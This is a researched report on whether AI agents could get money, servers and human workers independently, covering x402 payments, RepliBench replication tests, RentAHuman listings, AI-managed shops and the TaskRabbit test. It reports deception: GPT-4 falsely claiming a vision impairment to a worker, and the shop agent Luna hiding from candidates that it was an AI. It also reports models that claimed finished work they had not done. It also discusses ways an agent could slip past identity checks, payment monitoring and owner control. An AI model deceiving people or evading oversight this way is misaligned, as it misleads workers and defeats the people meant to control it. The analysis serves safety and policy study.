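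For an agent working alone, the face check is probably the hardest part. A human fraudster can sit in front of the camera, but an agent has to produce a face that looks alive. Criminals already use AI for this. FATF describes a country where they combined stolen details with their own to make "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. It also considers many anti-money-laundering systems poorly equipped to detect synthetic images. But FATF gives no success rate, and people were using the AI tools in its cases, so we can infer little from those cases about what an agent could do alone.

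A false customer also has to keep looking genuine after the account opens. In one of FATF's cases, a bank noticed a company's odd transactions and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. Such checks may need to change as forgeries improve. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects the typical sign of fraud to become "suspicious perfection" rather than obvious errors, according to Finance Magnates' *Three AI Shifts and a $40 Billion Fraud Problem*.

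Better forgery detection does not help when the customer is real. FATF describes a scheme in which AI agents recruit and manage straw account holders (people who let others move money through their accounts) and spread many small payments across hundreds of those accounts. Straw account holders can pass the document and face checks with their real identities, so the bank has to detect the scheme from the payments or from an account holder who reports it.

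### Paying without an account

A stablecoin wallet is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys, so software can create one instantly without an identity check. The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets an agent spend from such a wallet while browsing the web.

The name refers to 402, one of the number codes that web servers use to answer requests, like the familiar 404 for a missing page. Engineers set aside 402 for "Payment Required" in 1997, but hardly anyone used it, because fixed card fees made very small payments uneconomic, as Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains. Newer blockchains can settle a payment for a fraction of a cent.

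Suppose the potter's agent wants a report on mug prices that costs 5 cents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes the steps in such a payment. The agent requests the report, and the seller's server replies with code 402 and the price. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 5 cents from its wallet and resends the request with the authorisation attached. A facilitator, a service that processes the payment for the seller, checks the signature, puts the transfer on the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The seller can then release the report.

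To buy the same report, the potter would usually have to open an account with the seller and register a card. With x402, the seller needs only a valid payment. Other protocols work similarly, including the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and Tempo built. Dune, a blockchain data firm, uses it to sell queries at 5 cents a credit, and buyers don't need a Dune account.

Unlike an AP2 mandate, an x402 payment on its own does not prove that a person authorised it. Hodge points out that the payment sequence has no place for controls that assume a human decision, such as a confirmation step or a review queue, though the agent's owner can still add one. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, many agents can propose payments but have to wait for approval in the wallet. This protects the owner if the agent follows instructions, but an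 agent that controls its own keys can pay without approval.

### How much money moves through x402

Published totals for x402 range from $15 million to more than $50 million, largely because analysts count different things. Hodge starts with all the payments that known facilitators settled on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains. Between May 2025 and early September 2026, these came to $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments, an average of about 26 cents each.

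The data firm Artemis removes payments that it identifies as tests or wash trades, in which the same party is effectively both buyer and seller. It counted $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, or about 14 cents each, in research that Visa commissioned. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, Artemis does not publish its full method because projects could use it to evade the filter. Outsiders therefore cannot check it properly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the filter marked an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed", and 90% on the worst day.

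Coinbase counted a total of 165 million payments worth $50 million by April 2026, according to the news site TFTC. The dollar total is more than three times what Artemis counted over almost the same period.

| Who counted | Period | Payments | Value | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to early September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Everything through known facilitators on three blockchains |
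| Coinbase, via TFTC | Up to April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | The company's own cumulative total |
| Artemis, for Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Payments left after removing identified wash trades and tests |

The differences can be even larger over a short period. For the same 30 days, *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?* gives $24 million in reported volume, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after Artemis's filter.

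Chainalysis, another blockchain-tracing firm, looked only at Base and counted more than 100 million transactions. It also found that payments above $1 rose from 49% of the value in early data to about 95% by early 2026, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. The average payment can still be as low as 14 or 26 cents because most payments are tiny and a few larger ones make up most of the dollar total. For example, if buyers make a thousand payments of 1 cent and one of $190, the large payment accounts for 95% of the value, but the average is only about 20 cents.

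Some of the early growth had little to do with agents. The launch of a token called PING drew many users to x402 and sharply increased transactions, according to Chainalysis findings reported by crypto.news. Activity fell when interest in the token faded, but stayed well above its earlier level. The record week, in November 2025, totaled just over $10 million, according to the newsletter Cryptopolitan. By mid-August 2026, the average transfer was just under 4 cents.

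### How much of it comes from agents

None of these totals measures what agents spend, because a simple script can also pay through x402, and its payments look the same on the blockchain as an agent's. To estimate the agents' share, Hodge first removes wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. That leaves $25.6 million, about half the original total.

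He then applies two tests to the payers. The looser test counts a wallet as an agent's if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size, on the theory that an agent tries different services while a script repeats the same purchase. The stricter test also requires that this pattern continue for months and that the wallet either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5% of the $25.6 million under the looser test and 0.6% under the stricter one, or about $1.9 million and $150,000 over some 16 months.

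Either figure could be wrong. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that repeatedly buys one service would look like a script, so the tests may miss many real agents. A script that buys varied data could also be mistaken for an agent. TRM sells tools for monitoring such payments, so it has an interest in the subject, although a low estimate does not make its market look larger.

For comparison, if only 1% of the 10 million Americans who downloaded Meta's Muse agent had each made one purchase at the $200 average Birch reported, they would have spent $20 million. This supports Denton's point that most economic activity still runs through regulated firms. Agents mostly shop for identified people who use ordinary payment methods.

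Hodge estimates that agents moved a total of about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. That would not cover the rent for one server with eight advanced chips, which is about $14,600 a month at an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip.

However, agents can also send stablecoins directly, without x402, and a wallet can receive a large gift, as Truth Terminal's did. The x402 figures show that the economy of agents that support themselves is still very small, but they are a poor guide to what a single agent could afford if it found a generous donor or a profitable trade.

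### What the money buys, and where identity returns

The tiny payments mostly buy digital services, such as data, computing time and access to other software. Hodge found that in mid-2026 AI services again accounted for a larger share of the spending, mainly through a service that routes agents' payments to different sellers. An agent with a wallet could therefore buy answers from a more capable model without renting its own server, but it could not use x402 to pay a landlord who wants a signed lease and a bank transfer.

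FATF's customer checks apply to crypto exchanges and similar firms as well as to banks, so someone usually has to be identified when ordinary money is converted into crypto or back. If the potter buys $50 of stablecoins at an exchange and sends them to the agent's wallet, the exchange has a record connecting the two. If the agent earns tokens instead, there may be no such record. *FATF Publications* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Law, alerted regulated dealers in March 2026 to a new FATF report on the use of stablecoins through unhosted wallets, which their holders control without an exchange or other intermediary.

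The company that issues a token can sometimes intervene even when no exchange is involved. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value in x402 payments was in one stablecoin, USDC, and that nearly every seller asked for it. Circle, which issues USDC, can block a wallet from moving USDC. In August 2022 it froze about $75,000 at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned for their links to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from.

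This gives one company an unusually strong chokepoint. An agent could hold a different token, but it would struggle to find sellers who accept that token. However, an agent can create new wallets at almost no cost, so freezing is useful against a large sum in a wallet investigators have already identified, but much less useful against small sums in thousands of unfamiliar wallets.

Public registers could help connect wallets with their owners, but Hodge notes that registration is voluntary, most participants do not use it, and nobody verifies the ownership claims. Ordinary monitoring may also miss agents because it often looks for large payments. An agent could spend $5,000 in 100,000 payments of 5 cents, none of which would stand out. Monitoring the number of payments would reveal the activity, but not who was responsible.

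Facilitators could act faster because they see each payment before it settles and could refuse one from a suspicious wallet. If only a few facilitators handled most of the traffic, they would be the kind of central nodes that Farrell and Newman describe. But a seller who disliked the restrictions could move to a more permissive facilitator, so this chokepoint would work only if the large facilitators acted together or the law required them to.

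### Accounts that people lend to their agents

An agent can access money much more easily when an account owner who has already passed the identity check lends it the account. That person is still the account holder but might no longer approve each transaction.

Robinhood, an American brokerage, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. An agent can trade from a separate account that holds only the money its owner has put there, or shop with a virtual credit card that has a spending limit. Robinhood (2026) says owners can opt in to approving every card purchase.

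In late September, Robinhood began offering ready-made trading agents, which run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes confirmation before each trade as an option users can choose. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, states that trade approvals are on by default, so a customer who doesn't change this setting would still see each trade before it goes through.

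The rules are looser for agents that customers bring from elsewhere. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that such an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. The comparison site Finder adds that Robinhood was still introducing its approval feature for outside agents, so some customers did not have it. Those customers may get to confirm a trade only if the agent asks them.

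Even where approvals exist, owners have good reason to switch them off. Roberts reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents by late September, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. The figure may include much more than trades, but an owner who spent ten seconds approving each of 200 actions would need over half an hour every day. Many would probably stop reading the details long before they finished.

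A limit on the account is then more useful than a confirmation. If the potter puts $1,000 into the agent's account, the agent cannot spend the rest of the potter's savings, however badly it trades. Robinhood sends a notification after each trade and lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap. But it warns that an AI-driven strategy may be hard to monitor or stop in real time, and it makes customers responsible for the losses.

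Like Robinhood, eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect agents, according to Roberts. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that newly published tools increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions as well as read data, with the sharpest rise between June and July 2025. The institute relied on publishers' descriptions and did not check that every tool worked as advertised.

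This applies mainly to agents that misuse an owner's money. An agent trying to escape its owner would gain little from a Robinhood account, because the owner could see the trades and close the account. The agent would first have to turn the balance into something the owner could not recover.

### Renting a computer

An agent would need a computer as well as money to run without its owner. RepliBench, the AI Security Institute's April 2025 test of autonomous replication, measured whether models could obtain the weights of an AI system, get money or computing power, install a working copy on a new machine and keep it running. The test had 86 tasks in 20 families, and the institute published results for the five strongest models.

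For safety, the institute simulated outside services where it could. In one task, a model had to sign up for a simulated account with Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, and complete simulated email and text-message verification. A model that succeeded could evidently follow the steps, but a real provider might distrust the payment card or phone number, or suspend the account once it saw what the server was doing.

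The best model scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the institute used only the hardest version of each task. The score was pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to score 50%. That standard is too generous for a step where the first failure alerts somebody or closes the account, though it may be reasonable for software that can easily try again.

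The models may also have scored low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Some claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or left out parts of a task that seemed unethical.

Models were strongest at getting computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. They also struggled with realistic defences around model weights, and all of them failed the simulated KYC check. The institute reasoned that a model that could not do every part probably could not replicate by itself. Success at every part would not prove that it could, because a real attempt would have to combine them without anyone noticing.

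On 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four steps in a row would complete all four only 13% of the time, but with a 5% chance at each step, it would do so about once in 160,000 attempts.

Those 11 families covered getting weights, getting computing power, copying and persisting. They do not appear to include the KYC task, so the rise is weak evidence about whether newer models can pass an identity check. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in the real world, and had seen no evidence of any trying to do so spontaneously. Its tests covered models released up to October 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably score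 higher.

An agent's best chance of renting a server honestly is to use its owner's cloud account. A rogue agent could use that account too, until the owner noticed the bill. If it instead found a hosting firm that accepted stablecoins and didn't ask for a name, it would need a steady income, since the firm could switch off the server when the payments stopped. Governments could make cloud firms check identities as banks do, but a person who opened an account in their own name for the agent to use could pass that check too.

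### Computers that nobody bought

Recent tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, show that AI models can copy themselves to weakly protected machines without a payment or an identity check. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were cautious about the results because the researchers had told the models to replicate, provided the tools and deliberately made the target machines vulnerable. They also said that large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, so copying one across a well-monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic.

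A model's size also limits where a copy can run. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted in the article, thinks the most powerful models currently need too many resources to spread this way. He is more worried about criminals who use agents to speed up familiar attacks. These criminals could supply the money and identity themselves, so the agent would not need to find its own.

An agent on a stolen machine also depends on the machine's owner not noticing it. The owner's security staff may see unusual traffic or a chip that is busy at night, and they can disconnect the machine without knowing what is running on it. Unlike a bank clerk, they can act as gatekeepers without identifying anyone, but only if they are monitoring the machine.

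### Chips, power and repair

Whether an agent rents a computer or takes one over, people have to make the hardware and keep it working. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced chips with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments can use this chokepoint to limit how much computing power a country or company gets, but not to stop a particular agent, because an agent can rent a few hours on a chip that a cloud provider bought lawfully years ago.

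Technicians then install the servers, connect the cables and replace parts that fail. Failures are common in large systems. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled most of the interruptions, and the training needed significant manual intervention only three times. Automation can move work off a broken machine, but a person still has to repair it.

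These workers could refuse to serve an AI that was openly fighting humanity, but they are much less able to stop a single agent on a rented server. A technician who replaces a failed chip usually doesn't know whose software was using it. The provider's staff who can see customer accounts are more likely to notice the agent, and they can shut it down remotely.

How soon the loss of human workers would affect an AI depends on which workers stopped. Without a grid connection, a data centre relies on batteries and generators, and the generators typically have enough fuel for a few days at most. Broken parts would take longer to have a serious effect. If a tenth of the working servers failed each year and nobody repaired them, about 59% would still be running after five years, provided that the power and cooling lasted.

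An AI that wanted to expand would need people sooner than one that only wanted to survive. A new data centre requires land, building crews, transformers and a lot of electricity, and each involves contracts with firms that expect to know who their customers are. An agent might rent one server without attracting attention, but building a data centre in secret would be much harder.

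## Will people, or robots, do physical work for an agent?

An agent with money and a server still cannot collect a parcel or photograph a shopfront, so it has to find someone on site to do it. The website RentAHuman has offered to find that person since February 2026. Its listings are the best record so far of what software, or people using software, will pay strangers to do.

### How RentAHuman works

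Suppose the potter's agent needs photographs of the shop window from the street. According to RentAHuman's website, the customer posts a task with a location, a budget (perhaps $15) and the proof required (here, three photographs). People near the shop apply, and the customer picks one or lets an AI agent pick. The worker takes the photographs and submits them. The payment is held in escrow until the customer approves them, then released to the worker.

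An agent can send requests to the platform without opening a web page, either through an API (an interface that lets one program send instructions to another) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker, reports that the payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. During registration, the platform told the lawyer that paid tasks were not available in Iran. A payment chokepoint clearly exists, since one setting can shut out a whole country's workers. But a bank that handles the $15 payment learns only who paid whom, not what the photographs are for.

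### What the first listings asked for

Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded every active public listing on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the launch. Their paper, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, covers 303 listings. Of these, 204 came through the website and 99 (32.7%) came through software channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The platform records the channel, so posters cannot misreport it. The true share of automated posts may be higher, because a program that controls a browser looks like a person using the website.

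A listing posted through a software channel did not necessarily come from an autonomous agent, because a person can use an API directly or approve each request that an MCP program makes. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different names, one of them "Claude". Another system gave workers an address for their results that only works on the poster's own computer, which looks like a program's mistake. These signs are good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can leave them too, so they don't show how many of the 99 listings came from an agent that had decided for itself to hire someone.

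Workers could tell even less about who had posted a job. The platform's requester-type field read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Anyone who accepted a job that month had no reliable sign of whether the requester was a person, an AI agent or a script.

The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. One listing can hire many people, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. Requesters had marked only 37 listings (12.2%) as completed, and 35 of those showed no place filled. Since a requester can close a listing by hand, "completed" does not prove that anybody did the work or got paid.

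The researchers suspect that some requesters get applicants to do the work during the application stage and then disappear. In the one job a researcher tried, applicants were asked to follow an Instagram page. The researcher followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. Some of the 35 listings may have more ordinary explanations, such as people trying out a new site.

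Mehta and Deshkumar separately read all the listings and marked those relevant to security. They measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.86 for whether a listing was relevant and 0.81 for which of six classes of abuse it belonged to.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
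|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page, with places for 500 workers |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a crypto exchange through a referral link and passing its identity check |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as somebody else in job interviews |
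| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Unspecified help with one-time passcodes |

Some classes look much worse than others. Posing as another person at an interview is plainly dishonest. The largest class is much less clearly bad, since it includes requests to photograph a glacier and to hand a man a cold drink outside a club in Barcelona. A stalker or a spy could make such requests, but so could someone trying out a new website.

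The researchers also wrote seven simple screening rules that look for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, or a very large number of low-paid openings. Together the rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), one of them a false alarm. The rule about many low-paid openings accounted for 34 of the 51 correct flags. The paper does not explain why it counts 51 abusive listings here when its six classes add up to 35.

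The platform appeared to have no such screening at the time, so even crude rules would have been an improvement. But the researchers wrote these rules after labelling the same 303 listings, and the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also check each listing separately, so they can catch a request for a hundred email accounts but not three innocent errands that add up to something harmful.

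### Many profiles, little finished work

A later study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), found 981 records on 31 May. After it removed advertisements and other entries that offered no task, 779 listings remained, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other".

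Those labels come from users or the platform, and nobody has verified them. In February, the same kind of label was wrong or meaningless for every listing posted through software. Still, the platform's founder, Alexander Liteplo, gave a similar account in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), saying that most listings come from people who run or use agents. So far, RentAHuman seems to be mainly a place where people hire people, with some software in between.

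Only 48.5% of the May listings required any action in the physical world. The share was 75.0% among listings labelled agent or bot and 44.7% among those labelled human. This difference would fit with agents mostly hiring people for what software cannot do. But the 72 agent or bot listings came from 20 displayed names, and 30 of them were for field research, so a few busy accounts could have produced the whole difference. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study.

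Many requesters wanted more than physical work. Nearly a third of the listings (30.9%) asked for proof that identified the worker, and 24.4% asked the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Some of these requests are probably ordinary checks on the worker. In others, the worker also becomes an account holder, providing a name that the requester could not or would not supply. A platform built to sell physical work can therefore also weaken identity checks.

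The number of registered workers is a poor measure of how much work gets done. The platform reported 539,000 of them within two weeks of its launch. Mehta and Deshkumar's snapshot from the same period appears to show 295 filled places, about one for every 1,800 workers, and another figure in their paper implies even fewer. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports in its full title that the writer earned nothing. By the end of May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings. The platform now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile is free to create and may belong to someone who visited only once.

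So RentAHuman is not yet a large workforce for AI, but an agent that needs one errand run needs only one person, and willing people were easy to find. The February listings drew a median of 29 applications each. One seeking new email accounts drew 87, and the one about login codes drew 79. An application only expresses interest, and some people surely applied to everything they saw. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that workers avoided suspicious jobs, and they fit the doubters' premise that an agent can usually find one willing person.

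People have also completed paid jobs without learning the reason, at least when they had little cause to refuse. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The listing didn't say why, and someone did the job. In Budapest, an artist paid a person $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, although the artist had placed the order.

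### Two businesses with an AI manager

Andon Labs' shop and café test a different arrangement, in which people knowingly work for an agent day after day. Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop, started with a budget of $100,000, a three-year lease in the company's name and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It also recruited the staff. A summary of the launch in daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* adds that Luna did not tell some candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them.

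People do the physical work and a fair amount of the managing. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk, who says the job is "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests from the AI, Luna, to look for something in the back, because he doesn't want to leave customers alone. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers it a decent manager, especially when staff need time off.

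Luna's first dismissal of a worker, in August, depended heavily on people. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded only with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which Andon Labs staff reviewed and carried out. One of the company's founders told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

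Luna's independence is hard to judge. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and takes harder problems to "the Board". An SFGATE reporter who visited in September got the impression that people had to approve everything. The post is an AI's description of its own work, and the reporter saw only one afternoon, so neither account is conclusive. A log of which decisions people changed would be much better evidence.

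The shop has not made a profit. By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI model.

The Stockholm café had similar trouble. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and sends the baristas instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that in roughly its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, some of it on one-off setup costs. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs says this happens because records of earlier orders drop out of the limited text the model can process at one time.

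The baristas caught some of Mona's mistakes. In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. They also displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. An agent in that position could not pay for its own server, let alone a barista. But the losses are weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 could earn, because plenty of cafés run by people also lose money in their first year, and a model with a better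 memory might avoid the worst of the ordering mistakes.

These employees are much better able to object than someone who accepts an errand online. They see the whole business every day, know what the eggs are for, and can ignore a silly instruction without losing a day's pay. Stan attributes much of that protection to Andon Labs' guarantee of their wages, which means nobody's livelihood depends on the AI alone. An agent without a company behind it could not offer that guarantee, and it would have good reason to choose workers who see less of the business.

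*RentAHuman*, Y Combinator's page about the startup it invested in, lists an "AI-managed laundromat" among the platform's live deployments. According to the page, these deployments help the company learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from failures. The page gives no results, so the laundromat adds nothing yet to the evidence from Andon Labs.

More such businesses are likely. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a version of its own system that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking.

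### Who is liable when the worker does not know

Under a long-standing rule in English law, a hired worker who is used to commit a crime without realising it is an "innocent agent". Krook explains the rule with the case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. Because she knew nothing about the poison, the court treated her as an innocent agent and held her husband guilty of murder.

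The rule transfers responsibility from the person who acted to the person who planned the act. It works well as long as the planner is a person. If the planner is an AI agent, which the law doesn't treat as capable of having a guilty mind, responsibility has to pass to the user or the developer, or no one is responsible.

In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people online to register a company and arrange meetings, and the user is shocked to find out. In a second scenario, the user wants to rob a bank and gets an agent to plan the robbery and hire helpers. The likely criminal liability is quite different between the two scenarios.

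| Who | The agent starts a crime nobody asked for | The user orders the crime |
|---|---|---|
| User | Not liable, having intended no crime | Liable, even if others carry it out |
| AI agent | Not liable, because it is not a legal person | Not liable, for the same reason |
| Developer | Not liable, having neither intended nor foreseen it | Probably not, if the user got around its safeguards |
| Hired worker | Depends on what the worker knew | Depends on what the worker knew |

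So a criminal gains little legal protection from using an agent, and the record of what they typed may help to convict them. The gap is in the first column, where a crime can have a victim but nobody to prosecute. It is probably narrower than it looks in the table, because some offences require only recklessness, which could cover a user who ignored obvious warnings. A user who discovers the pyramid scheme and lets it continue also can no longer claim to have had no criminal intent.

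The case is harder when a user orders one crime and a worse one results. Krook relies on a 1985 ruling to argue that the user is responsible for a further crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possibility. But the UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that a person intended to help with the further crime. This makes it harder to convict somebody who knew an agent might go too far and let it run anyway.

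Hired workers are safe from conviction only if they do not know they are helping with a crime. Someone who suspects a crime and decides not to ask may have the guilty mind needed for a conviction. Krook would go further and hold both users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. That would give couriers a reason to ask what they are carrying. It might also discourage them from going to the police afterwards, since they would be reporting their own offence. A defence for workers who come forward promptly would avoid this.

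JURIST's commentary gives an example in which every worker could be innocent. Someone asks an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a building, another to photograph a second address, and a third to record which car is parked somewhere else. None of the workers follows anyone, and only the agent and the user combine what they report.

The author adds that a user may not have foreseen the agent's specific instructions, and civil claims usually depend on what a defendant should have foreseen. A victim who sues may therefore face the same gap as a prosecutor.

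Unpaid workers have the more practical problem of working out whom to sue. The contract cannot be with the agent, so it must be with the developer, the company whose account the agent uses, or the platform. Usually the best candidate is whoever authorised the agent, just as the potter would be the tenant under a lease that the agent accepted. But the worker has to find that person first, and in February the busiest MCP account on RentAHuman went by three names. Making agents traceable would help with this, even if it prevented no crimes.

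It is also unclear whether such workers count as employees. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work tightly. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The JURIST article argues that the case for employment is stronger when software specifies a task exactly and allows no discretion. That seems plausible for the 19.4% of May's listings that asked for work, availability or proof on repeated occasions, but much less plausible for a single ten-minute walk in Porto.

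### How long the hands must be human

Some people on RentAHuman earn money by recording themselves doing household chores so that robotics companies can train robots on the footage. If the training succeeds, an agent may eventually be able to use a robot for some of the errands it now has to offer to people.

Robots have worked in factories for decades, but a production line is about the easiest place for one to be useful. The factory's owner decides where everything goes, wants the robot there, and has staff nearby to deal with a dropped part. A robot running an errand in a stranger's building would have none of these advantages, and would have to cope with stairs, locked doors, rain and perhaps a resident who asks why it is there.

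Mistakes would also be more serious outside the factory. A robot that handles 95% of objects correctly will drop or misplace about 50 parts in every 1,000. That may be acceptable on a production line when somebody can pick them up, but an agent that sends a robot out alone has nobody there to help.

Most errands also involve several tasks, such as opening a door, finding the right parcel and carrying it out. If a robot had an independent 80% chance of completing each one, it would finish the errand only about half the time.

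Developers can test some of this in simulation, including whether the language model behind an agent could control a robot's body directly. But a fall does no damage in a simulation, while real motors wear out and real objects slip. Even a very high score in simulation would not show whether the model could control a robot on a real street.

People may keep these jobs even after robots become good enough to do them, because people may be cheaper to hire. A requester in Porto paid €9 to hire a person who was already in the city, brought their own phone and could get around without help. A robot has to be bought or rented, charged, insured and delivered to the right place. For varied errands in many cities, hiring people is likely to stay cheaper for some time. Robots should take over first where the same work repeats all day in one building, such as a factory or warehouse.

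A robot would also replace only the hired worker. Somebody has to own it and be responsible for it, so an agent using one would still need an account holder, unless it stole the robot or took control of it remotely. The chokepoint would move from the courier to the firm that rents out the robots. That firm would be better placed than a courier in some ways, because it could check who its customers are, keep a record of every job and stop all its machines at once. However, it would have to look for suspicious jobs deliberately, whereas a courier may happen to notice something wrong with a parcel and call the police.

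## When are people deceived, and when do they refuse?

The best-known example of an AI agent lying to a hired worker is the TaskRabbit test, published in 2023. GPT-4 lied to the worker to try to get a CAPTCHA solved, but humans supplied much of the plan, and the plan failed. People often retell the test as though it had succeeded.

### What happened on TaskRabbit

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran the test when it was called ARC Evals. Its staff helped the agent when it got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial, because they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what models could manage. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* reproduces most of the exchange.

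The staff gave the agent a false name, Mary Brown, along with a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. They also gave it the task of hiring someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed and described each page in text.

GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the 2Captcha account within about 15 minutes without asking what it was for. When GPT-4 tried to log in, the site showed it a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher deleted that idea and wrote in its place that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

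The worker solved the puzzle from a screenshot, and the site produced a second one. The worker then asked, with a laughing reaction, whether the customer was a robot that couldn't solve it. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker sent the second answer five minutes later, but by the time GPT-4 had left a five-star review and a 10% tip and gone back to the login page, the puzzle had expired. The researcher did not want to press the worker further and stopped there, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

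| Part of the task | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire somebody | METR staff |
| The TaskRabbit account, money and false name | METR staff |
| The job description, price and choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| The new 2Captcha account | The worker |
| The idea of asking the worker to solve the login puzzle | A researcher |
| The false answer about being a robot | GPT-4 |
| A successful login | Nobody |

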